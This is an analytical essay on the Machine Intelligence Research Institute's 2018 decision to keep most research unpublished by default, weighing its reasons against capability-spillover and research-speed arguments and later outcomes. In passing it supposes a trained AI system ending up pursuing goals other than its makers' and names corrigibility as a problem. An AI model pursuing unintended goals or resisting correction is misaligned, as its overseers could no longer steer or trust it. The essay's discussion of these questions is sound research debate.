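# MIRI's 2018 decision to keep its research unpublished by default, and its reasons

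## What MIRI decided in November 2018, and the research it covered

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. For years it published its results in papers and blog posts. On 22 November 2018 it announced a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", under which most of its results would stay inside the organisation unless it explicitly decided to release them. Nate Soares (2018), then the executive director, gave the reasons in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, a long post that also aimed to recruit software engineers.

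MIRI studies how to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most kinds of thinking. Alignment is the problem of getting a capable AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to a 2024 MIRI strategy update, the original plan was to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. By 2018 its leaders saw AGI as a likely cause of existential catastrophe, especially if developers built it by brute force with methods that nobody could interpret, but they disagreed about how much time was left.

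### The two research programmes

The older programme, Agent Foundations, dates from a 2014 research agenda. Textbook models of decision-making treat an agent as separate from its environment, interacting with it only through clearly defined inputs and outputs, like a person playing a video game. A real AI system would be part of the world it reasons about, and smaller than that world. It would also have to reason about itself, and its parts might pursue conflicting goals. In its December 2017 fundraiser, MIRI (2017) sorted the programme's recent work into four problems: how to define what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, how a reasoner with limited deductive ability can model a world that contains it, how to stop processes inside a system from pursuing goals of their own, and how an agent can safely delegate to another agent, such as its successor.

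In 2017 MIRI began a second line of work, which it called its "new research directions". The ideas came from Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein, who had started working on a precursor about three years before the announcement. Soares described three themes but withheld the technical content.

The most ambitious theme was a new foundation for optimisation, to be used in place of gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by many small adjustments that reduce error. Developers who use gradient descent can build a working system without knowing how it works. MIRI wanted a method as broadly applicable but transparent and alignable from the start. Soares did not expect it to compete on speed or convenience, and he wrote that nothing MIRI was investigating would soon be able to sort pictures of cats. A related theme was to find parts of cognition that an observer could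 follow *as* cognition. He did not want to return to the hand-written symbolic rules of early AI, or to ignore the processing below the level of explicit symbols. The remaining theme was to work experimentally on specific alignment problems, which he did not name, that were deeper than any yet put into a computational environment.

Soares said a little more about the methods. Staff built software to test their intuitions, and infrastructure to repeat those tests quickly. They wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematics, and often thought about it in terms of type theory, a branch of logic that gives every expression a type, so that a computer can reject invalid combinations before the program runs. Soares told prospective recruits that the work would give them clear feedback, since they could tell whether a program passed the type checker and whether they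 had a proof. Agent Foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician, but good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new work.

Outsiders had to guess at the rest. In the discussion under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a post on the forum LessWrong that linked to the strategy post, Charlie Steiner wondered what could replace gradient descent. Steiner pointed out that any kind of model that recognises cats would be very complicated, and suggested that one might build it from small reusable units, each about the size of a human thought. This doubt concerns a central part of the programme. Soares's published answer to such doubts was only that MIRI knew many such attempts were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed" and believed its own had a chance.

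### Deconfusion

Both programmes aimed at what Soares called deconfusion, which he described as becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He did not expect either programme to yield instructions for building a safe AGI.

Soares's simplest example is infinity. As a ten-year-old he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to show that eight equals nothing. The best mathematicians of 1700 could not have resolved this either. Georg Cantor later worked out that two infinite collections have the same size if their members can be paired one to one. If eight new items are added to the front of an endless list, the new list can still be paired with the old one, because every item just moves down eight places. Subtraction has no such definition, because taking one infinite collection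 away from another may leave nothing, eight items, or infinitely many, so the step that seemed to make eight equal nothing is invalid. By twenty Soares had absorbed the modern concepts without needing any of Cantor's talent. Deconfusion is much harder for the first person to achieve it than for the people who learn from them.

He also relied heavily on the example of Michael Faraday, who discovered a wide range of electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read that work and, according to Soares, condensed it into three lines. Soares compared MIRI's research in 2018 to Faraday's journal, "at best", and thought that most people could skip the journal and wait for the equations. The comparison supports secrecy less than he seems to have realized, because Maxwell got to the equations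 by reading Faraday, and nobody outside MIRI could now do the same with MIRI's notebooks. Soares did concede that secrecy would be a real loss for the few outsiders who were trying to resolve the same confusions.

Soares used the chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo to illustrate a confusion about alignment. Nobody needs to worry that either will take over the world, however much computing power it gets, and one intuitive reason is that such programs deal only with a board. Some of the difficulties of alignment seem to arise only once a system is "reasoning about the real world", but it is hard to say what that phrase means. It can't mean that the possibilities the system considers must literally include reality as it is, since ancient humans reasoned perfectly well in general without any idea that equations describe the universe. It might mean that the system must build inner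 models of the whole of reality, but then it is unclear why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts and a chessboard does not. Soares had no answer and suspected that the questions were themselves confused. His point was that nobody can precisely state this part of the alignment problem, let alone solve it.

Soares thought developers could reach AGI without clearing any of this up. Natural selection produced human brains through a very long run of small improvements, without any theory of brains, and gradient descent is also a long run of small improvements. The difficulty is in aiming the resulting system. Selection favoured whatever spread genes, but the brains it produced pursue things that only correlated with spreading genes in the past, so people now play video games and use birth control. A system that developers train hard towards one target may likewise end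 up pursuing another. He argued that to prevent this, researchers need far more precise concepts of "optimisation" and "aiming" than anyone had, and he admitted that he could not explain either word without taking care to avoid nonsense.

The evolutionary comparison supports well the claim that capability can arise without understanding, and gives fair support to the claim that a system can end up pursuing something other than what it was optimised for. It gives weaker support to the claim that theory of MIRI's kind is the remedy, and Soares himself wrote that he was not sure what it would take. One reader in the thread under Bensinger's link thought MIRI was causing some of its own confusion by using "optimisation" both for finding the highest or lowest value of a function and for an agent's rearranging of the world to suit its preferences. The distinction is sound, but it clarifies the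 worry more than it removes it, because training is optimisation in the first sense and Soares feared that it would produce an agent with the wrong preferences.

He claimed a track record for MIRI, which included contributing to today's understanding that AI accidents matter and that an aligned AI is possible at least in theory. (The argument for the second is roughly that an AI with good goals would have reason to keep them, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not now want people killed.) He also listed early statements of problems such as corrigibility, which is a system's willingness to let its makers correct it, and several new theories of rational decision.

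The result Soares dwelt on most was logical induction, from 2016. Ordinary probability theory describes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, and is therefore certain of every theorem, proved or not. But a working mathematician asked whether the trillion-trillionth digit of pi is a seven would sensibly answer "one chance in ten", even though the digit is fixed. Logical induction is a precise method for assigning such probabilities and revising them as proofs come in. It treats the probabilities as prices in a market, and requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Soares cared less about the algorithm than about the progress it marked, because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign these probabilities. He readily agreed that people who build machine-learning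 systems had no use for it.

Soares knew that outsiders would have trouble recognising this progress. He guessed that most people outside MIRI would see the new work as of academic interest only. He wrote that, for the time being, people had to recognise deconfusion mostly through abstract arguments, with weak support from concrete demonstrations. MIRI's staff had long-term models of which short-term feats counted as progress, but he did not set those models out, so nobody else could judge the work by them. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, said in the same post that without the concept of deconfusion MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

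### The rule and its reach

Under the new policy, most results "will remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". Such a decision would usually rest on "a specific anticipated safety upside", so showing that a result was harmless would not normally be enough. Soares named no person or committee to make the decision and set no time limit, and he expected some delays to be very long. MIRI might also release a finding without publishing it, by sharing it only with other closed safety groups or with a project that it trusted to take security seriously. Inside MIRI, researchers could share ideas more freely, because they could tell colleagues about an idea first and judge its dangers later, before it went any further.

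In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, Axios said MIRI was the first to stop openly publishing all of its findings. Axios called the decision the most extreme reaction it had seen so far to worries about dangerous research.

MIRI had been cautious about publishing before 2018. According to Salamon, it had tried "paranoidly" to make sure that logical induction was not dangerous before releasing it. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI announced that it would keep its new exploratory work private until at least late that year, both to avoid hastening AGI and to spare researchers from weighing the risks of each new result. It planned to review that arrangement in the autumn. In 2018 MIRI turned this temporary measure for one line of work into a standing default for most of its lines of work. MIRI had also expected in 2017 that writing up results would often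 be worth the effort, but a year later Soares listed that effort among the reasons not to publish.

MIRI's accounts of the policy's scope differ slightly. Soares applied it to "most of its research". Four days later, in a fundraising post, MIRI (2018) described it as a policy "for this research", meaning the new directions, and listed half a dozen sets of recent public results from Agent Foundations. A reader of that post could easily have concluded that the older programme was still open. Two years later, MIRI (2020) wrote that most of its other programmes were also nondisclosed-by-default, and that the work it did publish was unrepresentative of the whole. This fits Soares's wording better than the fundraiser's. Most likely, the default applied across the organisation, and MIRI kept the technical content of the new directions private while publishing a selection of its other work.

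In 2020 that selection included substantial work, such as Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a mathematical treatment of agency that does not take the line between agent and environment as given, and infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's theory of how to reason when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis considered. The programmes also overlapped. While working mainly on the new directions, Soares happened to solve the first form of "tiling agents", the Agent Foundations problem of how an agent can justifiably trust a successor that reasons as it does. He promised a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually", since he was no longer putting much time into writing papers.

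Individual researchers had a good deal of say in whether their work was published. When Evan Hubinger joined in 2019 after an internship at OpenAI, MIRI agreed to let him keep his research public by default. In *What I'll be doing at MIRI*, Hubinger wrote that he considered sharing essential to collaboration with the wider field, though he would still check each result for possible harm before publishing it. A comment beneath his post gives the clearest account of how the policy worked from day to day. Soares apparently wrote it, since MIRI (2019) linked to the page from its December fundraiser and credited him there with recent remarks about nondisclosure. He wrote that if all the researchers on a programme think it should obviously be public, then it should be, without much bureaucracy, and that the policy was there for researchers who felt uneasy. He also warned that the incentives in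 machine learning favour publication, so people would be too quick to judge their own work obviously safe.

This rule is looser than the one MIRI announced in 2018, which required a positive reason to publish a result. According to the later comment, a result needed only the confident agreement of the people who had worked on it, so a harmless finding could be published even if it had no particular safety benefit. The comment is also the best available evidence of who decides, at least in easy cases.

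In the strategy post, Soares summarized the case for the policy in five reasons: MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk; its half-formed ideas would be little use to a wider audience; it would reach the critical insights faster if it didn't have to explain and justify itself; those insights might conceivably help AI capabilities, and researchers thought more freely when they could set that worry aside; and even where the worry proved silly, it was better to examine it before publishing than before telling a colleague. He also listed drawbacks, including for recruitment, feedback and funding, and expected them to be substantial.

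He qualified all of this by saying that he was trying to convey what he believed and not necessarily why, and that he was not attempting an argument that would lead every rational person in his position to the same strategy. The caveat is candid, but it makes the post hard to judge. He never offered his reasoning as complete, so a gap in it does not refute him, but his confidence alone gives an outsider little basis for deciding whether he is right.

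## Testing the claim that publishing could speed up AI capabilities

Of Soares's five reasons, the fear of speeding up AI capabilities applies most widely outside MIRI, since any safety researcher might share it. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, whether or not they do what their makers intend. Safety research has a capabilities externality when it speeds up progress in capabilities as a side effect. Soares argued that successful deconfusion might yield ideas that also help people build more powerful AI, and that MIRI should release its results slowly because nobody could tell beforehand which ideas those were.

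### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used two analogies for what success might look like. In the harmless case, MIRI's insights would resemble interval arithmetic. Computers store most numbers only approximately, and small errors can build up over a long calculation. A program that uses interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper bound in place of each number. If a number lies between 4 and 9, the square-root routine returns 2 and 3 as bounds that must contain the true root. The programmer learns how wrong the answer could be, but the calculation runs no faster. Such insights would make alignment possible without opening new routes to AGI, and Soares thought MIRI should spread them as widely as possible so that AI developers would adopt them.

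In the risky case, MIRI's insights would resemble probability theory. People relied on probability and statistics to discover machine learning, and researchers still use them to understand what their programs do. A typical image classifier gives each possible label a probability, and training adjusts the network to make the right labels more probable. An engineer can build a program that recognizes pictures of cats without thinking much about probability, and the theory alone cannot recognize them. If MIRI's insights were like that theory, Soares thought it "much less clear" that spreading them would do good.

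The new research directions look closer to probability theory, because a general alternative to gradient descent could interest people who only want more powerful systems. Soares expected the alternative to be slow, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it.

Soares's claim that nobody can tell in advance which insights would advance capabilities is plausible but proves little by itself. The same is true of almost all mathematics, and few people would keep mathematics secret for that reason. Soares therefore needed a reason to think the risk was unusually high. He argued that alignment and capabilities are so closely related that many insights are "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless", though no abstract idea could meet that standard if it were taken literally.

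The fear that publishing could speed up AI capabilities is also hard to reconcile with Soares's view that MIRI's half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders, since an idea nobody can use is not dangerous. He answered that it may take five or ten years to see where an insight leads, so the harm would come from people who worked on it for years. That is possible, but AI developers have far more ideas than they can try. They mostly take up those that come with impressive results, and MIRI's ideas came with few such results.

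MIRI had acted on this fear before it had a general policy. It checked logical induction, a 2016 result, for danger before releasing it. Anna Salamon, whom Soares quoted, said the result involved "only a moderate amount of math and no practical engineering". She added that MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of rational choice, which she called an even more extreme example. The check shows that the worry was sincere and that MIRI could review a major result and then publish it without keeping everything private by default. But if an insight's consequences take ten years to appear, reviewers can learn little from a check before publication.

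### The value and cost of waiting

Waiting to publish keeps MIRI's options open until it knows more. Soares wanted to decide later which findings to develop, with an eye to "differential technological development", which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. MIRI could also decide later whether to tell the public or only groups it trusted. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* supports this last point by arguing that the effect of even a purely technical advance depends on who receives it and what they do with it.

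Soares acknowledged that the later MIRI releases a result, the less time others have to build on it, and the more likely somebody else is to waste effort finding it independently. In the discussion under Bensinger's link to the strategy post, a commenter called TurnTrout, who was planning a dissertation on AI systems of limited agency, said it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's hidden insights. Duplication does have some value. John Maxwell pointed out in the same thread that NASA has had three teams write the same software separately, because they are unlikely to all make the same mistake. But that method depends on comparing the versions, which isn't possible when MIRI keeps its result to itself.

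A made-up example shows how these considerations trade off. Let *p* be the chance that an insight is risky, *B* the benefit of publishing a safe one, *H* the harm of publishing a risky one, and *c* the benefit lost by waiting to find out which it is. Publishing now is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH*. If MIRI waits to find out and publishes only if the insight is safe, the result is worth (1 − *p*)(*B* − *c*). The figures below use *B* = 1 and *H* = 3.

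| Chance of the risky kind (*p*) | Benefit lost by waiting (*c*) | Value of publishing now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.71 |

Waiting is better whenever (1 − *p*)*c* is less than *pH*. If the chance of danger is one in five, MIRI should wait unless delay would remove more than three quarters of the benefit. At a one-in-twenty chance, it should publish even if delay would remove only a quarter of the benefit.

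The formula overstates the value of waiting, because it assumes that MIRI eventually learns the truth and that nobody else discovers a risky insight in the meantime. If there is an even chance that someone else does, and the harm then follows anyway, waiting in the first row is worth 0.3 instead of 0.6. It stops being worthwhile once delay destroys more than three eighths of the benefit.

The example also shows a tension between MIRI's statement that it was in a hurry and Soares's defense of "potentially very long delays". An alignment insight loses nearly all its value if it reaches developers after they have built AGI, so if AGI is near, *c* is close to *B*. MIRI could reply that it was in a hurry to do the research and could share the results quickly with a few trusted groups. This reply is fair only if the developers who reach AGI are in those groups or listen to them.

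### How close AGI now looks

Soares conceded that the danger matters less if AGI is near. If deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was already close to producing AGI, developers would have little time to turn MIRI's ideas into new capabilities, and the ideas would have most of their effect when applied directly to deep-learning systems. But because MIRI's staff disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive, he was unwilling to adopt a policy that was safe only if AGI was close.

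By late 2026 the condition looks much closer to being met. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately and substantially slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, the highest chance any of them gave of the first milestone arriving before 2029 was 50 per cent. They changed their minds mainly because the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was about twice its historical rate.

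Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean review of AI forecasts, reports that a Forecasting Research Institute panel gave a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms leading professionals at non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost. But the shorter forecasts deserve more weight. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's estimate, and when Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, almost everyone had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all.

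Soares's own reasoning therefore leans towards publishing an insight found today, at least if it applies to existing systems. But he assumed that an abstract idea takes years to become a working method, and AI systems that do research could shorten that time. They could also rediscover withheld ideas more quickly, which would make secrecy less effective. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, calls the balance between help and harm unsettled, because a system that speeds up defensive science can also speed up offensive science.

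None of this shows that the fear was unfounded in 2018. An idea MIRI published then would have had eight years to develop by now, which is within the five or ten years Soares had in mind. The better evidence against him is that developers got this far with gradient descent, the method MIRI hoped to replace, so an insight from MIRI would have had to improve on a method that was already working very well.

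In the thread under Bensinger's post, a commenter called rk suggested that someone unsure whether AGI needs fundamental new insights could support both MIRI's caution and open work on aligning systems like today's. If AGI does need them, rk reasoned, researchers should share them carefully. If it does not, they can work on aligning systems built with current methods, and that work could not contribute to the kind of AGI that needs new insights. This position is consistent, and it is a sensible hedge for a donor or a research field. But the open work could still speed up capabilities, because research that makes current systems more reliable can also make them more useful, and so bring in money to build stronger ones.

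### The wider debate over withholding safety research

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined much of this question in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), before MIRI announced its policy. He wrote that sharing safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", unless it also gives away much of a developer's other science or code. MIRI's fear falls under that exception. But Bostrom expected a little more openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development, and he worried more that it would make the race between developers closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, a less careful one may overtake a leader that needs six months to add safety controls.

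Bostrom and Soares also drew opposite conclusions from long timelines. Bostrom reasoned that if advanced AI is far off, whatever researchers publish now would have spread by the final stage anyway, so early openness does little harm. Soares reasoned that if AGI is far off, people have more time to develop an idea in ways that advance capabilities. Both can be right, because Bostrom was considering how close the race would be in its final stage, while Soares was considering how soon AGI would arrive.

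Another of Bostrom's points counts more directly against MIRI. He argued that developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capabilities, because they get more objective feedback on capabilities, and that outsiders can help correct the error. He allowed that an unusually altruistic and safety-minded group might lose focus by letting in less conscientious people. MIRI might well have thought of itself as such a group, but that would not protect it from its own mistakes.

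*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* sets out a rough way to estimate the stakes, proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Let *A* be safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, which he put at 1 or 10 per cent. Let *B* be how much they speed up capabilities if they ignore side effects, as a fraction of how much they would by working on capabilities directly; he guessed 10 per cent. Let *C* be the harm from a month of faster capabilities divided by the benefit of a month of faster safety work. On the higher guess for *A*, safety research that ignores side effects speeds up capabilities by about 1 per cent. Even perfect caution is then worthwhile only if it slows safety work by less than *A* × *B* × *C*, which is 10 per cent if *C* is, for example, 10. On these numbers, a policy that stops outsiders from using most results is hard to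 justify unless privacy makes the research itself much faster.

The estimate is an average, though, and MIRI feared a rare insight with a very large effect. Cameron D. (2026), in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, gives some support to that fear. Cameron D. argues that some questions, including how to align AI and how human intelligence works, have so many parts and possible approaches that a newcomer may well find something the specialists missed. Safety researchers often assume instead that capabilities researchers have already thought of anything they might say. Cameron D. admits to having no clear idea what to do about this.

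The size of the spillover also affects how much to invest in safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In most of the cases Gan tested, the laboratory loses little by committing to safety research before anyone knows how well it will work, but this does not hold if the safety work also advances capabilities. The model cannot show how often that happens.

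Computer security offers a precedent for openness. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), its practitioners have overwhelmingly favoured research on tools useful for both protection and attack, partly because nobody can learn to reduce the harms without studying them. But *Autonomous Research Agents* cites a warning by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe against applying the norms of software security wholesale to AI, since the balance between attackers and defenders varies by field. Nobody can withdraw a published idea that makes AI more powerful, whereas a software company can usually repair a flaw after someone publishes it.

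A different worry is that good safety work may make AGI arrive sooner even if no developer borrows an idea from it. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, calls a problem legible if company leaders and governments understand it well enough to hold back an AI system until someone solves it. Solving such a problem removes a reason to wait, which leaves less time for the illegible problems, those that decision-makers do not understand. One commenter distrusted any argument that people should avoid good work because others might respond badly to it. Dai also gives a version of Christiano's reply, that researchers may have to solve the legible problems to learn how to tackle the illegible ones.

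MIRI's problems were extremely illegible, since Soares said he could not even state them precisely. By Dai's reasoning, this made them good problems to work on. But Dai also says that making an obscure problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it, and nobody can do that in private. MIRI could have published clear statements of the problems, as it had done years earlier with corrigibility, while withholding possible solutions.

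## Testing the claim that privacy would speed up the research

MIRI's leaders thought they would have more ideas in private, even if none of those ideas were dangerous to publish. Soares forecast that the policy would bring "a significant net speed-up to our research progress", and he gave four reasons. He argued that researchers shied away from ideas they might later have to keep secret, and that they spent attention on how their work would look to others. He also argued that writing up half-formed ideas took time and helped few readers, and that MIRI lost less by staying quiet because it was trying to do research, not to build a field or win people over. He published no measurement or comparison to support any of these reasons.

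Only the concern about researchers shying away from ideas is a reason for secrecy itself. A researcher can ignore audiences, write no papers and do no outreach while still posting rough notes on a public website.

### Walls inside researchers' heads

A researcher who works in public knows that anyone may see their ideas, including people who could use them to advance AI capabilities. Nobody has yet checked a new idea for that danger, so the researcher shies away from it before it has fully formed. Soares wrote that people who look only for ideas they could share with everybody rule out everything that is "only probably safe". He thought those ideas might well include most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for.

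His evidence was his own experience, his colleagues' reports, and trials of "closed" retreats and research rooms. Everyone there understood that nothing they said would leave the room, except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support. Participants reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely.

These reports are believable, but they describe how the thinking felt, not what it produced. A retreat also changes more than secrecy. In its 2020 review, MIRI said that small research retreats seemed to spark unusually productive conversations, and it attributed much of their energy to novelty and a fixed end date. During the pandemic that year, many of its researchers moved to rural areas and lived together in groups. They found "surprisingly large benefits", including shorter feedback cycles, although the disclosure policy had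 not changed. MIRI could have separated these effects by holding similar retreats with and without the promise of secrecy, then checking some months later which ideas had lasted.

In the discussion under Bensinger's post, Ben Pace wrote that this argument had surprised him more than the others and asked whether anyone recognised the experience. David Manheim replied that he did. People in biosecurity, he wrote, avoid talking publicly about how to prevent the threats that worry them, because bad actors might get ideas from it, and keeping what they think about separate from what they discuss is a real burden. So the inhibition is not unique to MIRI. But a nondisclosure policy removes that separation only among colleagues. MIRI's researchers still had to remember what they could say to a visitor or to a friend at another laboratory.

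### Attention, writing and outreach

Soares did not think freed attention was a major consideration on its own. He observed that early-stage science had often come from people who worked alone or in remote places, perhaps because they could develop a new way of dividing up a subject without constantly translating it into other people's terms. He added that many startup founders had found "stealth mode" (keeping a company's work secret) tremendously useful for focus, but he named none of them.

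Pace cited the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who said that three years of working in isolation, from 1945 to 1948, gave him a lasting confidence in his own ability. Grothendieck thought that most of the more brilliant people he had known left a shallower mark on mathematics because they stayed within limits set by their milieu. This is good testimony about solitude but a poor test of MIRI's policy, because people tend to remember the habits of those who succeeded, and Soares and Pace had no count of the isolated scientists who got nowhere. Grothendieck also later did his most celebrated work among many collaborators, in a seminar whose published notes run to thousands of pages. His career is better evidence for a period of solitude early on than for a standing rule against disclosure. MIRI also had a less drastic remedy, since Soares was already encouraging researchers to worry less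 about wide appeal in the work they did publish.

Soares argued that readers got little from the time MIRI spent writing, since people who had read its papers often badly misunderstood why it wanted the results. He partly blamed the format. He knew of no academic venue in AI for announcing that one had become a little less confused about something, and a clarified idea usually sounds obvious once stated. He apologised that his own papers had explained badly what he had been confused about.

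These points support writing differently as much as they support not writing. Soares also mentioned in passing that the researchers became less confused while writing the logical induction paper. If so, writing is part of this kind of research, and a group that gives it up to save effort also loses some progress. In the LessWrong thread, Donald Hobson suggested that where a formal paper would take too long, MIRI could post rough scraps once it understood an area well enough to be confident they were safe. He thought dedicated readers would read them despite the roughness.

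Soares believed that outreach already made up a large majority of the research activity inspired by worries about AGI, including technical work that people chose partly to draw others in. He thought MIRI would add more by working directly on the core problems. He expected that researchers would have to clear up some confusions before they could clear up others. He also thought history showed that small communities often make such breakthroughs, and that the ideas spread fast once they are coherent. Pace largely agreed. He called the policy "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field, but thought it made sense for an organisation that planned to do only research for the next few years.

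This argument suggests that secrecy does less harm, but it doesn't show that secrecy makes anyone faster. The point about serial work is even a reason against secrecy, because outsiders cannot start on the next step until somebody shows them the previous one.

### The costs MIRI expected to pay

Besides harder fundraising, the drawbacks Soares listed were harder recruitment, slower progress for researchers elsewhere, less outside feedback and the overhead of keeping secrets. He wrote that these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy for most of its research years earlier. By 2018, though, money was less of a constraint, and outreach felt less like MIRI's particular strength than it had before the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where prominent AI researchers met to discuss safety.

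Harder recruitment was the only drawback he promised to work hard to offset. A group that shares less has fewer chances to try out collaborators. MIRI relied instead on workshops, internships and a summer programme, and it relaxed its demand that new staff share its research taste. MIRI (2019) reports that at the end of 2017 it aimed to hire about ten research staff in two years. It had hired eight, with a ninth due to start in February 2020, which would bring the research team to 20. About half of that period came after the announcement, so secrecy evidently did not severely limit hiring in the short run.

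Hobson worried that privacy would hurt recruitment in the longer term. He thought a bright young person who might join in five years would read MIRI's published work to find out whether they could do it, and would arrive having thought along the right lines for years. MIRI scaled back the private programme after two years, too soon to tell whether he was right.

Soares was "not presently very worried" about slowing down researchers elsewhere, because few of them shared MIRI's confusions. He invited those who did to get in touch or apply for a job. Alex Turner, a doctoral student who posted as TurnTrout, feared duplicating MIRI's unpublished insights but said he understood the policy and thought it might be beneficial.

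MIRI expected the remaining drawbacks to apply in full. The loss of feedback was probably the most serious of these for the pace of research. John Maxwell's case for independent teams applies here too, since outsiders might notice a flaw that MIRI had missed. Soares could answer that outsiders misunderstood MIRI's theory too often for their criticism to help much. That answer is weaker for the new directions than for Agent Foundations, because the new directions involved a lot of software, and a competent outsider can find a fault in a program without sharing the philosophy behind it.

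The overhead is harder to estimate. Conjecture, an AI alignment company, acknowledged that secrecy can hurt productivity when it published its internal rules for handling dangerous information. A former researcher has given the most detailed description of this overhead at MIRI.

### Secrecy between colleagues

Jessica Taylor (2021), in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, wrote that MIRI became very secretive about its research after its leaders came to expect AGI sooner, around 2017. Many of her colleagues worked on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. She and other researchers were told not even to ask each other what they were working on, because anyone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were supposed to discuss their projects with an executive instead, who could connect people doing similar work.

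Taylor worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, so she was describing the period when MIRI had just begun its new directions, before it announced the policy in November 2018. Soares replied that he thought she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that he felt misunderstood or misconstrued in a few places. His example concerned a hypothetical plan for using advanced AI. He did not dispute what she wrote about secrecy between colleagues, but this is only weak confirmation, because he also said he did not want to go through old conversations in detail.

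If Taylor remembered correctly, the rule worked against one of the main benefits that Soares later claimed for privacy, the freedom to share ideas with colleagues before judging their dangers. Under the rule she described, researchers could share ideas freely only within their own project, and one executive had to notice every useful connection between projects. Soares wrote in 2018 that connections between strands of work that had seemed unrelated were among the things that most excited him. The usual reason for such rules is that each extra person who knows a secret may leak it. MIRI may well have dropped this one by late 2018, since Soares's reasoning then assumed that colleagues could talk.

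Taylor also recalled that people discouraged her from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, on the grounds that a real conversation about it would bring AI sooner. Her account is relevant to the flinching that Soares described, which he traced partly to the "conservative security mindset" that MIRI tried to encourage in its staff. Privacy may therefore have helped researchers partly by relieving a fear that MIRI had taught them, and a research group with less of that fear could expect to gain less from it.

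### How the forecast fared

In December 2019, a year after the announcement, Soares reported in MIRI's fundraising post that progress had been steady but "slower than expected". He felt a little less confused each week. For example, he might notice that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and arrangement, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated, which would simplify the frameworks. He expected exciting results on core alignment problems "reasonably soon". But he had expected such results earlier, so he was disappointed by how much time had gone into straightening out his own thinking.

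In December 2020 MIRI published Nate Soares's verdict that the private project he had been most excited about, the search for an alternative to gradient descent, had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the domain was inherently too difficult, or whether the underlying theory was flawed. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved on to different experiments. In its newsletter, MIRI described the outcome more mildly, as less concrete progress than it had expected.

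The project's failure counts a little against the forecast, because the pace MIRI expected in late 2018 presumably included the gain from privacy. But MIRI forecast that the research would go faster in private than in the open, and nobody ran the open version for comparison. When a project was unlikely to succeed anyway, its failure is weak evidence about what raised or lowered its chances. Suppose, with invented figures, that the project had a 10 per cent chance of success in the open and a 15 per cent chance in private. Privacy would have improved its chances by half, but it would still have failed 85 times in 100 instead of 90. A reader who initially thought this effect and no effect equally likely would, after learning of the failure, put the probability that privacy helped at about 49 per cent.

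How much the privacy policy affected progress also depends on which of Soares's possible explanations is right. If the domain was simply too hard, privacy hardly mattered. If MIRI executed badly or built on a faulty theory, outside critics might have caught the problem sooner, in which case secrecy is partly to blame. But they might also have missed it, or taken up the researchers' time with objections to a theory they had misread. As long as MIRI withholds the work, nobody outside can help it find out which explanation is right.

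The closest thing to a comparison is an offhand remark by a MIRI employee in the discussion under MIRI's fundraising post (MIRI, 2025). The employee called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency elsewhere. The employee said that an ambitious research push involving many people had resulted in "(essentially) nothing", but still thought it had been the right bet. The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so it may be the programme that began in 2017, with the dates given loosely, or a later attempt.

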